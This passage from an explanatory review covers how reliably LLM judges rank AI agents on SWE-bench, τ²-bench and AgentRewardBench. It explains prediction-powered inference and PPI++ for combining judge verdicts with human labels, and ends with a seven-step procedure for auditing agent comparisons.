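The coding judges saw only the patches. A judge that can read the whole trajectory, or run the code, might accept fewer wrong patches and treat agents more evenly. The three judges' false positive rates therefore apply to judging from patches alone, not to LLM judges in general.

The tests are also an imperfect reference, and their errors vary between agents too. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, report that stricter tests reject between 10.8% and 23.2% of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified, depending on the agent. The resulting score inflation varies between agents by about 2 points beyond sampling noise, which matters because neighbouring agents on the leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. This variation is small compared with how much the false positive rates of Li's judges differ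 between agents.

Li is the study's only author. The code and individual verdicts are not public, so other researchers can't easily check the analysis. GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, also helped to design the study and analyse the data. However, Li set the main hypotheses in advance and reports the ones that failed. One of these was that judges would more often accept a failed patch if other agents had solved the same issue. The AgentRewardBench data had suggested this, but the SWE-bench judges accepted such patches less often.

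### Close comparisons

Other evidence also suggests that a judge can be better at ranking many agents than at choosing between two similar ones. Bodhwani and colleagues compared a judge based on Claude Opus 4.8 with τ²-bench's own grader on 25 agent configurations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. When two configurations' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the judge rated the worse one higher less than 1% of the time. When the gap was smaller, it did so 31% of the time (the 27 of 87 pairs already mentioned), compared with 50% for a coin toss.

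Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because each success rate is an estimate. The 31% also has a wide interval, from 12% to 50%. Even so, a developer can use this judge to reject a clearly inferior agent, but not to choose between the two best.

Bodhwani and colleagues also tried to improve the ranking by using human ratings to reweight the simulated customers. This raised the correlation with true success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data they used to set the weights, but the correlation fell to 0.68 on a type of customer they had left out. The only method that helped with close pairs was to leave some undecided. When the judge ranked only pairs whose judged gap was larger than its sampling noise, it chose the worse agent in 14.8% of them. Developers would then need another way to decide the rest.

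Huang found that the choice of grader also changed which agent ranked first on AgentRewardBench. Expert labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead of GPT-4o, with success rates of 33.9% and 32.8%, while a GPT-4o mini judge put GPT-4o first. The two rates were so close that a small difference in the judge's errors was enough to reverse the order.

Close comparisons can remain unsettled even without a judge. Huang also examined the top ten submissions on SWE-bench Verified using only the test results, giving each software project equal weight and ignoring gaps of less than two points. Of the 45 pairs, 39 had no clear winner. When Huang allowed for making 45 comparisons at once, every interval for the difference between two submissions included zero. Judge error adds to this uncertainty, which is already large even when evaluators compare both agents on the same tasks.

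### Adding a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines many judge verdicts with a smaller number of reference labels. To compare two agents, evaluators judge both agents' runs on every task, then draw some tasks at random and label both agents' runs on those. The estimate is

gap = labelled gap + *w* × (judged gap on all tasks − judged gap on labelled tasks)

where *w* is the weight given to the judge. In the original method *w* is 1. A later version, called PPI++, chooses the weight that should give the narrowest interval. With a weight of 0, the evaluators ignore the judge.

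Suppose the judge's scores show a 5-point gain over 500 tasks. The evaluators label a random sample of 100 of these tasks. On that sample, the judge's scores show a 6-point gain, but the labels show a 1-point gain. The original method estimates the gain as 1 + (5 − 6) = 0 points. Giving the term in parentheses a weight of 0.2 changes the estimate to 0.8 points.

The part in brackets corrects for chance differences between the labelled tasks and the rest. Here the judge favoured the new version slightly more on the labelled tasks, so those tasks may happen to suit it better. Over many random samples the bracket averages zero, so for a fixed weight the judge's errors can't bias the estimate, even if they differ between the agents. A poor judge only makes the interval wider than necessary.

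This depends on drawing the labelled tasks at random from the ones being compared. Lee and colleagues warn that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labelled runs have a different success rate from the new ones, so they prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction. But that correction requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, and in Li's data they often differ between agents. Labelling a random sample of both agents' current runs avoids both problems.

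The method is reliable but saves few labels. In Li's simulations with 80 labelled SWE-bench tasks, the 95% interval for the gap had an average width of

- 14.9 points with the labels alone
- 19.8 points with the original method
- 14.2 points with PPI++.

The original method made the estimate less precise because it gave too much weight to a poor judge. PPI++ narrowed the interval by about 5%, and by 13% on AgentRewardBench, where the judges were better.

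The saving depends on *r*, the correlation between the judged and true differences from task to task. Ideally, the judge multiplies the value of each label by

1 / (1 − *r*²).

A correlation of 0.71 would double it, but the median in Li's SWE-bench comparisons was 0.21, which adds only 5%. One reason the correlation is low is that two versions of an agent mostly pass and fail the same tasks. In these pairs, results differed on 10% to 28% of tasks, and only those tasks show which version is better. A judge can estimate one agent's success rate fairly well and still add little to a comparison.

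In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the reduction was even smaller. This limit matters most for the newest agents, which may be more capable than any available judge. It doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when the judge has an answer key.

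### How to audit a comparison

If tests or a database check already measure what matters and run quickly, developers should use them on every task. An audit is useful when the reference labels are expensive, for example because experts have to read each run. The procedure below draws mainly on Li's recommendations, with additions from Huang and the evidence on human labelling.

1. **Define success and the smallest gap that matters.** Decide which policy violations make a run a failure. Huang uses two points as the smallest meaningful gap when there is no better basis for choosing one, but a company should consider what it would cost to switch agents.

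2. **Run both agents on the same tasks.** Give them the same time limits, tools and computing resources, and have the judge grade every run without the agent's name. If the judged gap is large and previous audits found the judge reliable at that distance, this may be enough to reject the weaker agent. If the gap is small or the decision is important, continue.

3. **Choose how many tasks to label.** Li recommends at least 40, because the intervals are less reliable with fewer. Most comparisons need far more. Suppose the true gap is five points and the agents' results differ on 25% of tasks. An 80% chance of detecting the gap then requires:

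| What the comparison is about | Labelled tasks without a judge | With a judge (*r* = 0.46) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A fixed set of 300 tasks | 217 | 202 |
| A fixed set of 500 tasks | 305 | 276 |
| Similar tasks in the future | 778 | 613 |

The correlation of 0.46 is the median for AgentRewardBench. With the SWE-bench median of 0.21, the judge would save only about 3 of the 217 labels in the first row.

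4. **Draw the tasks at random and label both agents' runs.** Labelling only the runs that look suspicious, or only those where the judge prefers one agent, would bias the result unless the analysis accounts for it. Li tried a valid design that labelled more of the tasks on which the judge's verdicts for the two agents differed, and it was less precise than random sampling with PPI++. The people who label the runs should not know which agent produced each one or what the judge decided, because annotators may change their labels to match a judge's explanation.

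5. **Estimate the gap and its interval.** Use PPI++, or the labels alone if the judge adds nothing. If the interval includes zero, the audit has not shown which agent is better. If it excludes zero but the estimated gap is smaller than the one chosen in step 1, there is probably a difference, but it may not justify switching.

6. **Report the judge's error rates for each agent.** The audited runs provide estimates of both the false positive and the false negative rate, which show readers whether the judge favoured one agent. Developers should not use these rates to correct the next version's score without first labelling some of its runs.

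7. **Repeat the audit for each important release.** Some teams regularly regrade a fixed set of labelled runs to check that the judge hasn't changed. This can reveal that a provider has updated the judge's model, but it can't detect new mistakes on a new agent's runs, because the fixed set doesn't contain any.
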